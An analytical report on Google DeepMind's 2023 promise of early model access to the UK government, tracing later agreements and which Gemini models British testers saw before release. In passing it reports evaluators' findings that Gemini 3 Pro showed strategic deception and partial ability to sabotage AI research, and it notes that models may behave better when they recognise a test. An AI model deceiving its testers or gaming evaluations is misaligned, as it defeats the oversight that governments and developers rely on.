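# Google DeepMind's June 2023 promise to give the UK government early access to its AI models

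## What Sunak announced on 12 June 2023

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, opened London Tech Week, a technology conference, with a speech on innovation and artificial intelligence. He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their AI models for research and safety purposes. The commitment was voluntary; no British law required an AI company to show the government a model before putting it on sale.

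Google formed Google DeepMind, its AI division, earlier that year under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The division is based in London, but its parent company is American, and the British government has little legal power over that company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are also American. Sunak called the three "the frontier labs" because they build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

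### The Taskforce and the case for government testing

The government's team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, was only a few weeks old. In April 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers gave it a first £100 million and modelled it on the country's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. (A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on a huge amount of text, images or other data and can be used for many different tasks.) Safety was only part of the plan. Ministers also wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption of AI, planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, and expected the first pilots to be in public services. By June, Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as funding for AI safety, and as more than any other government had dedicated to it.

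The UK government renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023 it became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, as the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the Taskforce since June, stayed on as chair. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

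Sunak gave his reasons for wanting the government to test these models itself in an October 2023 speech (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, that they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

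The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) contains a fuller version, given to MPs by two of the people working on the policy. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for that autumn's AI summit, used the example of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI finished it in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely with its own staff. Clifford thought that was responsible but doubted it would last. OpenAI had had no significant rival with a chat product at the time, and by late 2023 each extra month of testing meant another month before customers could use the new model. Private companies also don't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science and technology department, added that the science of evaluation was itself young, which strengthened the case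 for public money. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone plan a biological attack.

Pre-deployment access means outside testers can use a model before the public can. The timing matters because after release, anyone with an account may find a danger before the testers do. Priority access is weaker. It means better or faster access than ordinary users get, but not necessarily before release.

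### From Downing Street to London Tech Week

Sunak met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023. The fullest account of the meeting is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published some twenty months later. According to TIME, Sunak surprised the visitors by saying that he wanted to discuss the risks of AI, then got each of them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release, so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers. TIME attributes part of its story to two people with knowledge of the meeting, but gives no separate source for the agreement on access.

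The joint statement from the day of the meeting, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention access to models. The chief executives agreed to "work closely with" the Taskforce, in a passage that is mostly about using AI to improve public services. The statement also mentions voluntary actions that the companies were considering to manage the risks. Perhaps the three chief executives made the promise at the meeting and the government held the announcement for a more prominent occasion, or perhaps the two sides agreed on it over the next three weeks. TIME's report is the only source that supports the first explanation.

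TIME reports that when Sunak announced the agreement, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. A small team inside Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

The promise takes up one sentence of Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", and that this would help to build better evaluations and help the government understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

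The "they" in Sunak's announcement are the three companies he had just named, and he was speaking for them. Hassabis appeared in conversation with the prime minister at the conference that same day. *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI* (Davies, 2023) reported that Hassabis called for much more research into AI systems so that "we can put the right guardrails in place", and that he recommended the precautionary principle. Davies quotes nothing from Hassabis about giving the government access to models.

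The trade publication Tech Monitor asked Google DeepMind and the other two companies how the access would work, but only Anthropic replied, according to Morrison in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Anthropic said it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating, but did not explain the access. A search found no statement about the access from Google DeepMind in June 2023, though it did not cover the company's own blog. The evidence that Google DeepMind promised anything that month is therefore Sunak's word, which the company does not seem to have disputed.

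Sunak did not name a recipient either. Morrison understood that the models would go to "UK researchers" and some of the risk research to British academic institutions. Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the promise in almost the same words and named the Taskforce as the recipient.

The promise is unclear mainly because of the phrase "early or priority". "Early" most naturally means before public release, though Sunak did not say so. "Priority" means only that the government comes ahead of other users. Because Sunak said "or", a company could keep its word by giving either kind of access.

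Sunak said "models" without specifying all, new or frontier models. The government would use the access to learn, "for research and safety purposes". That phrase is broad enough to cover the Taskforce's older interest in the uses of AI, since Sunak spoke of opportunities as well as risks. It does not give the government a say in whether a model goes on sale.

Several things that one would expect in a working agreement are missing altogether:

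- Which models the promise covers, or who decides.
- How long before release the access would begin. OpenAI had taken six months to test GPT-4, and a single day would also count as "early".
- What kind of access. It could mean the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or it could mean hosted access, where testers send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. (The two sides were soon at odds over the weights.)
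- Any duty to act on the findings. A company could hear from British testers that its model was dangerous, release it the next morning, and still have done everything that Sunak said it would do.
- An end date, so that nobody can tell whether the promise was for the next model or for every model after it.

### Three ways to read the promise

On the most demanding reading, Google DeepMind promised access to every major model before its release. The word "early" and the unqualified plural "models" support this reading. So does the purpose of the access, because evaluations of dangerous abilities are most useful while the developer can still hold the model back. This reading is also the closest to what TIME says the chief executives agreed to in May. Much of the press understood the promise in a similar way. Hersey (2023) wrote in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*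 that the companies would share early versions of new models, and the headline added that this was for "safety screening". Morrison wrote of "early access to new foundation models". But "new" and "screening" are the reporters' words, and neither reporter wrote that the promise covered every model. This reading also makes the words "or priority" redundant.

A middle reading is that the company promised access before release to some models and something less for the rest. On this reading, "or" means early access for one model and priority access for another, with the choice presumably left to the company. The absence of the word "all" also fits this reading. No outlet seems to have proposed it at the time, although a few were wary. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was not clear what the companies would share, and that the promise did not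 necessarily mean complete access to the models and their code. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) still described the contents of the pledge as unclear. Its larger concern was that, with no legal framework yet in place, the companies could use the partnership to influence how Britain approached the safety of their own products.

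The least demanding reading is that the government would get privileged access, regardless of when. A company could satisfy it by giving the Taskforce special terms on a model already on sale. The word "priority" directly supports this reading, and Sunak's October speech also fits it. He said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" and did not mention release dates. One June report, The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*, came close to this reading by leaving out "early" and "priority" and mentioning only access, though perhaps just to shorten the announcement.

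Read strictly, Sunak's sentence requires only privileged access. Most listeners probably heard something closer to a promise of testing before release, and a government that wanted credit for AI safety had little reason to correct them. The difference matters for judging Google DeepMind's conduct, because the company could release a major model that no British tester had seen, and disappoint almost everyone who had read the news in June, without breaking the promise as Sunak worded it.

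### The Bletchley Park agreement

Testing before release came up again, in plainer terms, at the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a group of governments and AI companies agreed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments included those of the United States, Japan, France and Germany. Google DeepMind and its parent, Google, were both parties, whereas in June Sunak had named only Google DeepMind.

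The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, and the tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The text does not include the words "or priority", but it also contains no promise by a company to hand over a model and no list of models or dates for each company.

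In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak described it more strongly, as a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release, and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In a comment the government published that day, Hassabis said he was "excited" about the new institute and wanted a collective effort on "robust safety tests and evaluations". Like his remarks in June, the comment does not mention access to Google DeepMind's models. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) observed that Sunak did not explain how, if at all, the new agreement differed from the June commitment.

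Six days after the summit, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had agreed to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing for extreme national security risks, and referred them to the published statement. That is more than the statement contains, though it may reflect what the companies said in the closed session. He said the arrangement was non-binding and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He believed that the companies had entered into it in good faith, and he called it a continuation of the work that had started over the summer.

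Bletchley made the timing of the June promise clearer and brought in Google and several other companies, but it did not make the promise more binding. Any firmer commitment would have to come from the separate access agreements between the institute and each company. Clifford called these "very complex documents", with commercial, intellectual property and security sensitivities. He indicated that some terms were already in use, but five months after the speech the government was still negotiating the agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

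## How the institute uses Google's models, and on what terms

Neither the government nor Google DeepMind seems to have published the access agreement that Clifford told MPs was still under negotiation in November 2023. Public knowledge of its terms comes from press reports, the institute's description of its own methods, and Google's technical reports on Gemini, its main family of AI models. Most of these sources describe "the companies" or "external testers" in general, so readers must partly infer what British testers do with Gemini.

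### Weights or hosted access

Testers who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, so they can ask it about classified material without that material leaving the building. They can train the model further, which may remove the refusals the developer built in, and so find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. They can also study the weights for signs of how the model reaches its answers.

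Hosted access usually means black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The developer chooses which version of the model the tester uses and how long access lasts. It can also offer further access without handing over the weights, such as the ability to turn off the safety filters or to fine-tune the model remotely (give it a small amount of further training).

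According to TIME, the government at first asked the companies for their models' weights, in the weeks after Sunak's speech, and relations grew strained. The weights were the companies' most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If the companies gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. The government dropped the request when it soon became clear that the tests it had in mind would work through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that they should never have made the request. TIME does not name these officials, or separate Google DeepMind's position from those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

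This reasoning combines a technical explanation, that the testers did not need the weights, with one about bargaining power, that officials had also concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than getting the weights. The technical explanation was probably sound in 2023, because the institute mostly wanted to know whether a model would give dangerous help to someone who asked for it, and testers could find that out by asking the model. Even in early 2025, the institute had neither the equipment nor the specialists to examine the weights of a frontier model.

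The explanation is weaker for harder questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that evaluations could not confidently rule out all risks, and that with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence could only be done inside the companies. Irving said the institute would "ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future." Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue more generally that outside evaluators have to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. One such risk, which the institute now studies, is that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. A tester who sees only its answers may struggle to tell it from a safe model.

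### What Google gives its outside testers

*Gemini* (2023) describes how outside groups tested Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models. The groups had black-box access to a December 2023 version for "a number of weeks". They could send large batches of prompts through Google's cloud service or type into a chat window. They had no access to the weights, the model before its final training, or the training data. Those using the cloud service could turn off some safety filters, but Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, so that testers would see roughly what a customer would.

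*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar terms for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers used AI Studio, Google's website for software developers, and could turn the filters down or off "in line with what is available on AI Studio", as ordinary developers could. Google doesn't name the groups in either account, so the British institute may have had better terms.

The institute has been fairly specific about what it wants. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, its staff asked for:

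- a "helpful only" version of the model, which follows instructions without the training that makes it refuse harmful ones, alongside the version the public will get
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- fine-tuning
- regular conversations with the company's own testers, including their internal results.

The reason for the first request is that a refusal doesn't show what information a model could provide. Somebody who later finds a way around the refusal can still get that information, so a tester who saw only refusals will have underestimated the danger.

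No public document seems to show that Google has given the British institute a helpful-only Gemini. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI did provide such versions when the institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and also let testers read the reasoning of its automated misuse monitor. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. So a company can give deeper access without handing over weights. Access is still limited across the industry, though. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

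### Who can watch the tests

The drawback of hosted access for the tester is that every prompt arrives on a computer the company controls. TIME reports that some researchers worried a company able to watch the tests could manipulate its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. If test questions end up in the training data, even by accident, the model's later scores mean little because it has already seen the questions.

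As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, so they use substitutes instead. Irving's example was asking about a harmless virus, since a model that can give detailed experimental advice on that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This seems a reasonable way to measure what a model can do. It is less useful for checking safeguards, because a model might help with the harmless virus and still refuse to discuss the dangerous one.

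Google has since confirmed something close to the no-logs promise. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that "zero-logging protocols" and contractual safeguards had long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. They were describing external testing in general and did not mention Britain in this connection. It would also be hard for the institute to check that Google keeps no logs, and TIME describes no way for it to do so.

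Not all of Google's testers keep their prompts secret. The groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google their findings and the raw material, including the prompts and the model's responses. Sharing prompts after a test is less of a problem than being watched during it, because Google cannot use them to prepare for a test that is already over. But the testers cannot rely on the same prompts in a later test.

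In the pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026, a technical safeguard replaces part of this trust. The model and the test questions both go into a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment, so that Google cannot see the prompts and the testers cannot see the weights. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the privacy-software developer OpenMined, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small ones, and the government partner as Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with staff of the British institute and Anthropic, which used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. Nobody seems to have announced a British test of Gemini in an enclave. The method would in any case only prevent Google from watching the tests,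 and testers would still be unable to examine the model's internal workings.

### Timetables, findings and publication

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault (summarised in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). They also wanted the institute to work faster. The complaints came from unnamed sources close to the companies, who pointed out that companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the tests.

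Google may or may not have been among the companies complaining. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* lists Google and DeepMind among the companies pressing for clarity, but Gale gives nearly the same list as examples of companies that signed up to testing at Bletchley. Digital Watch may have confused the two groups.

Hogarth answered that the companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, and that the institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said the institute would share findings "as appropriate" and that, if it found risks, the government would expect companies to act before launch. Neither gave a timetable or said how serious a finding would have to be to require action.

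*Early lessons* contains a fuller answer on timing. The institute's staff design their experiments and draft the outline of the report before they connect to a model, so that they can start immediately. They then work through up to three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting |
| 2 | Manual work, including new attacks and some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
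| 3 | Full expert attacks on the model, sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier leads to testing in the next. The institute described this scheme as a work in progress, but the figures suggest how much early access matters. If Google opened the connection a week before launch, the institute would have time for little beyond the automated tests, which it considers too imprecise to support strong claims alone.

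One way to deal with the shortage of time is to test an earlier, similar model. The institute was considering this in 2024, and Google's outside testers have done so. Google DeepMind explained in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that these testers had examined an earlier version and that the final one showed no "material capability change", a judgement Google made from its own tests.

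The companies had also asked what would happen after a bad result, and that was not settled. The institute wrote that it and the companies still needed shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities and an understanding of what a company should do when a model crosses one. It was also still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security. In practice the exchange seems to be informal. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that the institute shares the problems it finds and the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Google describes a more formal process for Gemini 3 Pro. Its staff compared outside testers' findings with their own and used them in deciding whether the model had reached one of the danger levels in Google's safety rules. They concluded that it had not.

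The public hears much less, because the institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. According to TIME, it gives security and intellectual property as the reasons. Both are real concerns, since a detailed report on how to get weapons advice out of a chatbot would also show readers how to do it, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. But secrecy can also protect a company that ignored a warning, and outsiders can't tell when that is happening. The New York Times found in 2026 that the institute still shared much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

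Google publishes summaries of outside findings. Its Gemini 3 Pro report includes one group's conclusion that the model had "moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. But Google calls the testers "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether any given finding is the British government's. This secrecy is avoidable, since the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it.

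### The memoranda of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 the UK's science and technology department published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, signed it with Hassabis. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without binding them. Most of this one is about using Google's AI in schools, public services and science. One sentence bears on testing. It is mainly about joint safety and security research, but it also states that Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

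The memorandum is firmer than Sunak's "early or priority access" in several ways. It has a named recipient, the signature of Google DeepMind's chief executive, and a term of 36 months. The promise now covers "frontier models", but the memorandum contains no list of them and no test for what counts as one. Google DeepMind also undertakes to exchange more technical information with the institute, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating.

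However, the memorandum drops the word "early" and more or less replaces it with "technical", which it does not define. "Technical" might mean deeper access than a chat window provides. As in 2023, "priority" does not mean "before release". Elsewhere, the memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to Google's scientific tools, where the phrase can hardly refer to safety testing before launch. The memorandum still sets no notice period and does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before the public does. It also does not cover weights, logging or the publication of test results.

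Those terms may be in another document. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", but it does not affect any binding agreements that exist or may follow. This provision could refer to the access agreement that Clifford described, or it could be a standard legal precaution. The contracting party is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

The institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum the same day. Its text does not seem to be public, and the two sides describe it slightly differently. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for Google that the partners would share "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions data and ideas but not models. Both announcements promise joint publications, which is new, though a joint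 research paper is different from a published test of Gemini.

Both accounts also include research on AI's economic effects and on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google adds a third area, on models that follow instructions correctly but still harm the user's wellbeing. The institute called its two areas "initial", so the difference may be minor. Isaac and Larter presented this as an expansion from testing into more basic research. They wrote that the institute had been testing Google's most capable models since November 2023, but not that it had tested them before release. Without the text of the research memorandum, outsiders can't tell whether it is binding, though that would be unusual.

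### Terms from 2026

In May 2026 Google DeepMind signed an agreement with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in plainer language than the British memorandum. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, which is a summary and not the agreement itself, describes it as covering evaluation both before and after public release. It also says developers "may provide" models with safeguards reduced or removed, which leaves that decision to the company. Both provisions are among those missing from the British memorandum.

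Britain may have obtained similar terms. In August 2026 Marta Granados Hernández wrote for CEPA, an American think tank, that the institute had "in recent months" reached agreements with Google DeepMind and three other companies, which had shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. Granados Hernández, who held a Google-named fellowship at CEPA, did not cite a document or give the terms. The article may describe a new agreement, or it may only restate the December memorandum in more generous language.

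## Which Gemini models were tested, and whether before release

Neither the AI Security Institute nor Google seems to have published a list of the Gemini models that British testers received. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, says the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, and the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the total at more than 30 by December 2025. Both totals cover all companies, and neither source lists the models counted.

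Only three Gemini models have even a rough date of access in public sources. In January 2025, TIME reported that the institute had access to Gemini Ultra before its release. Later that year, Google told TIME that the institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 (Pichai, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*) mentions early access for the institute.

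| Model | First release | When the institute got it | What the institute tested | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google models at the Taskforce, 2023 | – | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has named one |
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Before release, date unknown | Help with biological weapons and computer viruses | TIME, citing three unnamed people |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024, in stages | Unknown | Unknown | – |
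| Gemini 2.0 | From December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | After release, date unknown | Unknown | Google, to TIME |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a "preview" | Before release, date unknown | Unknown | Google, in Pichai |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected users | Unknown | Unknown | – |
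| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, to cyber defenders first | Unknown | Unknown | – |

The institute has probably tested several of the models marked "unknown" at some point, because it also regularly evaluates publicly released models, which it can do without anyone's permission.

### The Taskforce and Gemini Ultra

No testing is recorded for the first five months after Sunak's announcement. His October speech mentioned "privileged access", which suggests that the Taskforce may have had some access to Google's models by then, but he didn't name a model, and Isaac and Larter date the testing partnership only from November 2023.

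Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023 and opened Ultra to the public in February 2024. TIME was the first to report that the institute had tested Ultra before that launch, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known. This does not rule out serious risks that Google had already found.

The timing fits Google's technical report, which describes unnamed outside testers spending weeks with a December 2023 version of Ultra. Those weeks would fall before the February launch. But the claim that the institute was one of those testers still depends on TIME's three sources.

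Some second-hand evidence suggests that Google DeepMind gave the institute access to its models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given such access. In the Center for AI Safety's summary of the article, only Google DeepMind had done so, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to. The Center, an American research nonprofit, gave the example of Anthropic's Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarised the same article a little more gently, saying that three of the four developers had "yet to provide" the access they had agreed to at Bletchley Park.

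Neither summary names the Google model, though Ultra is the most likely candidate. Politico and TIME may also have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent.

Whether the other three companies had broken a promise is harder to establish. The published Bletchley statement contains no such promise, so the case against them depends on what they said in private or on Sunak's account of the agreement. Politico's account of who had handed over what by April 2024 does not conflict with the later record, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models that TIME lists as tested before launch, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both came out after the article.

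### Gemini 1.5 and 2.0

There is very little public information about testing of the next two generations, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. According to TIME, the institute had tested "at least three" frontier models before release by January 2025, and the magazine named Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 or 2.0 could have been tested too, but nobody seems to have said publicly that the institute had either of them early.

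The AI Security Institute's own publications don't establish which Gemini models it tested, or whether it tested them before release. In May 2024 it announced its first technical results in its *Fourth progress report*, but those tests covered models that the public could already use. Six months later Ilott and Leung, its director and its chief technology officer, wrote that Google DeepMind was among the companies that had worked with the institute to test "their most advanced models". They did not name the models or say whether the tests came before release.

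### Gemini 2.5 Pro

This is the one case in which Google has said that the institute got a major model late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, claiming that it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing at the time. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the safety report was missing because the release was experimental, meant to put the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them once the model reached full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days before Doshi's comments, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

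Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google would not answer direct questions about whether British or American government testers had been given access to the model. The company said only that testing had taken place before release.

Google published a model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was a few pages long, with a brief section on safety and nothing about outside testing. One AI governance expert called it "meager", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with test results for specific dangers, which concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvement in areas such as hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them, and neither did a longer technical report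 published in June.

In August, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with outside firms including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received it only after 25 March. Google did not say how long after, or what the institute found.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares AI companies, partly using their answers to a survey. It reports that the deepest access any of Google's outside testers had to Gemini 2.5 Pro was to a version called "Preview 05-06", with the safety filters off. Google released that version on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. Yet the same entry credits an outside tester with three to five weeks of continuous "pre-deployment" access. This is easiest to explain if Google was counting back from the finished version, which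 it released in June, and treating everything earlier as not yet deployed.

### The lawmakers' letter and the Seoul commitments

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 MPs and peers from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on children's rights online. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and say which government bodies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

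Google's spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI [the institute] and other third-party testers". This was true, but it didn't say when the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Nolan's article in Fortune included the statement without the timing that Google had given TIME, so readers could easily have concluded that the institute had checked the model before its release.

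The letter's signatories relied on the Seoul commitments, not the June 2023 promise. Google and other companies made these voluntary pledges at the summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, and the UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* identifies two of the commitments, and the case against Google is much stronger on one than on the other.

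Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and considers the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Doshi said Google had run its own tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The phrase "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to consider outside tests. The commitment lists independent evaluators and the companies' "home governments" as examples of who might run them, and Google's home government is arguably the American one. So Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without showing it to the British institute and still keep commitment I. PauseAI more or less concedes this, since it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment.

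Google's record on commitment VIII is harder to defend. Under it, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", Google could have kept this promise in March with one sentence saying that no government had yet tested the model. Instead it declined to answer reporters in April, published several documents that mentioned no government, and gave the facts to a magazine five months after the release. The best defence is that commitment VIII sets no deadline and doesn't specify where the explanation should appear. On that view Google did comply, though slowly and through a spokesperson. But an explanation of who tested a model is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on it, and by August they had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for months. The charge seems to me fair on disclosure but overstated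 on testing.

### Whether a preview counts as deployment

Google's defence depends largely on its description of the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental". If only releasing the finished product counts as deployment, Google had not yet deployed the model, and both the safety report and the institute's tests could wait until June.

Companies do learn things from early users that they can't learn in-house, and a label warning people that the model is unfinished is better than no label. It would also be odd to demand a full report for a trial with a few hundred software developers. But this release went to hundreds of millions of people, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as well as from a finished one. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared it to a carmaker inviting the public to report back "when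 the brakes don't work". The company also chooses the label and how long to keep it, and it labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental or a preview for nearly three months.

By November 2025, Google was treating a public preview as a deployment, at least for its own tests, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow definition. It also released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", but in the model's safety report Google DeepMind described running its full set of danger tests for "the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and judged Gemini 3 Pro "acceptable for deployment".

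### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In the launch announcement, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" (Pichai). They wrote this in the past tense on launch day, so the access must have come before release. This is better evidence than exists for Gemini Ultra, because the company itself put it in writing. They did not say how long the access lasted or which version of the model it covered.

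What the institute did with the access is also unclear. Some of the unattributed outside findings in Google's safety report are quite specific:

- On chemical and biological weapons, the model might save time for people with technical training, but gave little help to those without it, and sometimes hindered them.
- On extremism and harms to democracy, testers sent about 75,000 prompts and got few overtly harmful answers.
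- The model was better than earlier Geminis at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently manage complicated sabotage.
- In certain limited circumstances it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception".

Google's staff thought the last of these very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at hiding what it was doing. Apollo Research may well have made that finding, since it specialises in testing models for deception. The institute may have made some, all or none of the others.

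Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, a more powerful mode of the model, for some weeks to allow "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers". It did not say whether the institute was one of the testers.

Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google was said to have done with Gemini 3. Narayan answered on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The answer did not confirm the claim about Gemini 3 either. However, the question was about models already released, and Google had voluntarily disclosed the same information about Gemini 3 two months earlier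 without any obvious harm.

### The models of 2026

The institute's role in testing the 2026 Gemini models has not been established. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, while customers were still waiting for the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro (Sankrityayan, 2026, *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*). Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, and this one did roughly the same work as its predecessor for less money. Google could reasonably argue that it was not a frontier model and so fell outside the December 2025 memorandum.

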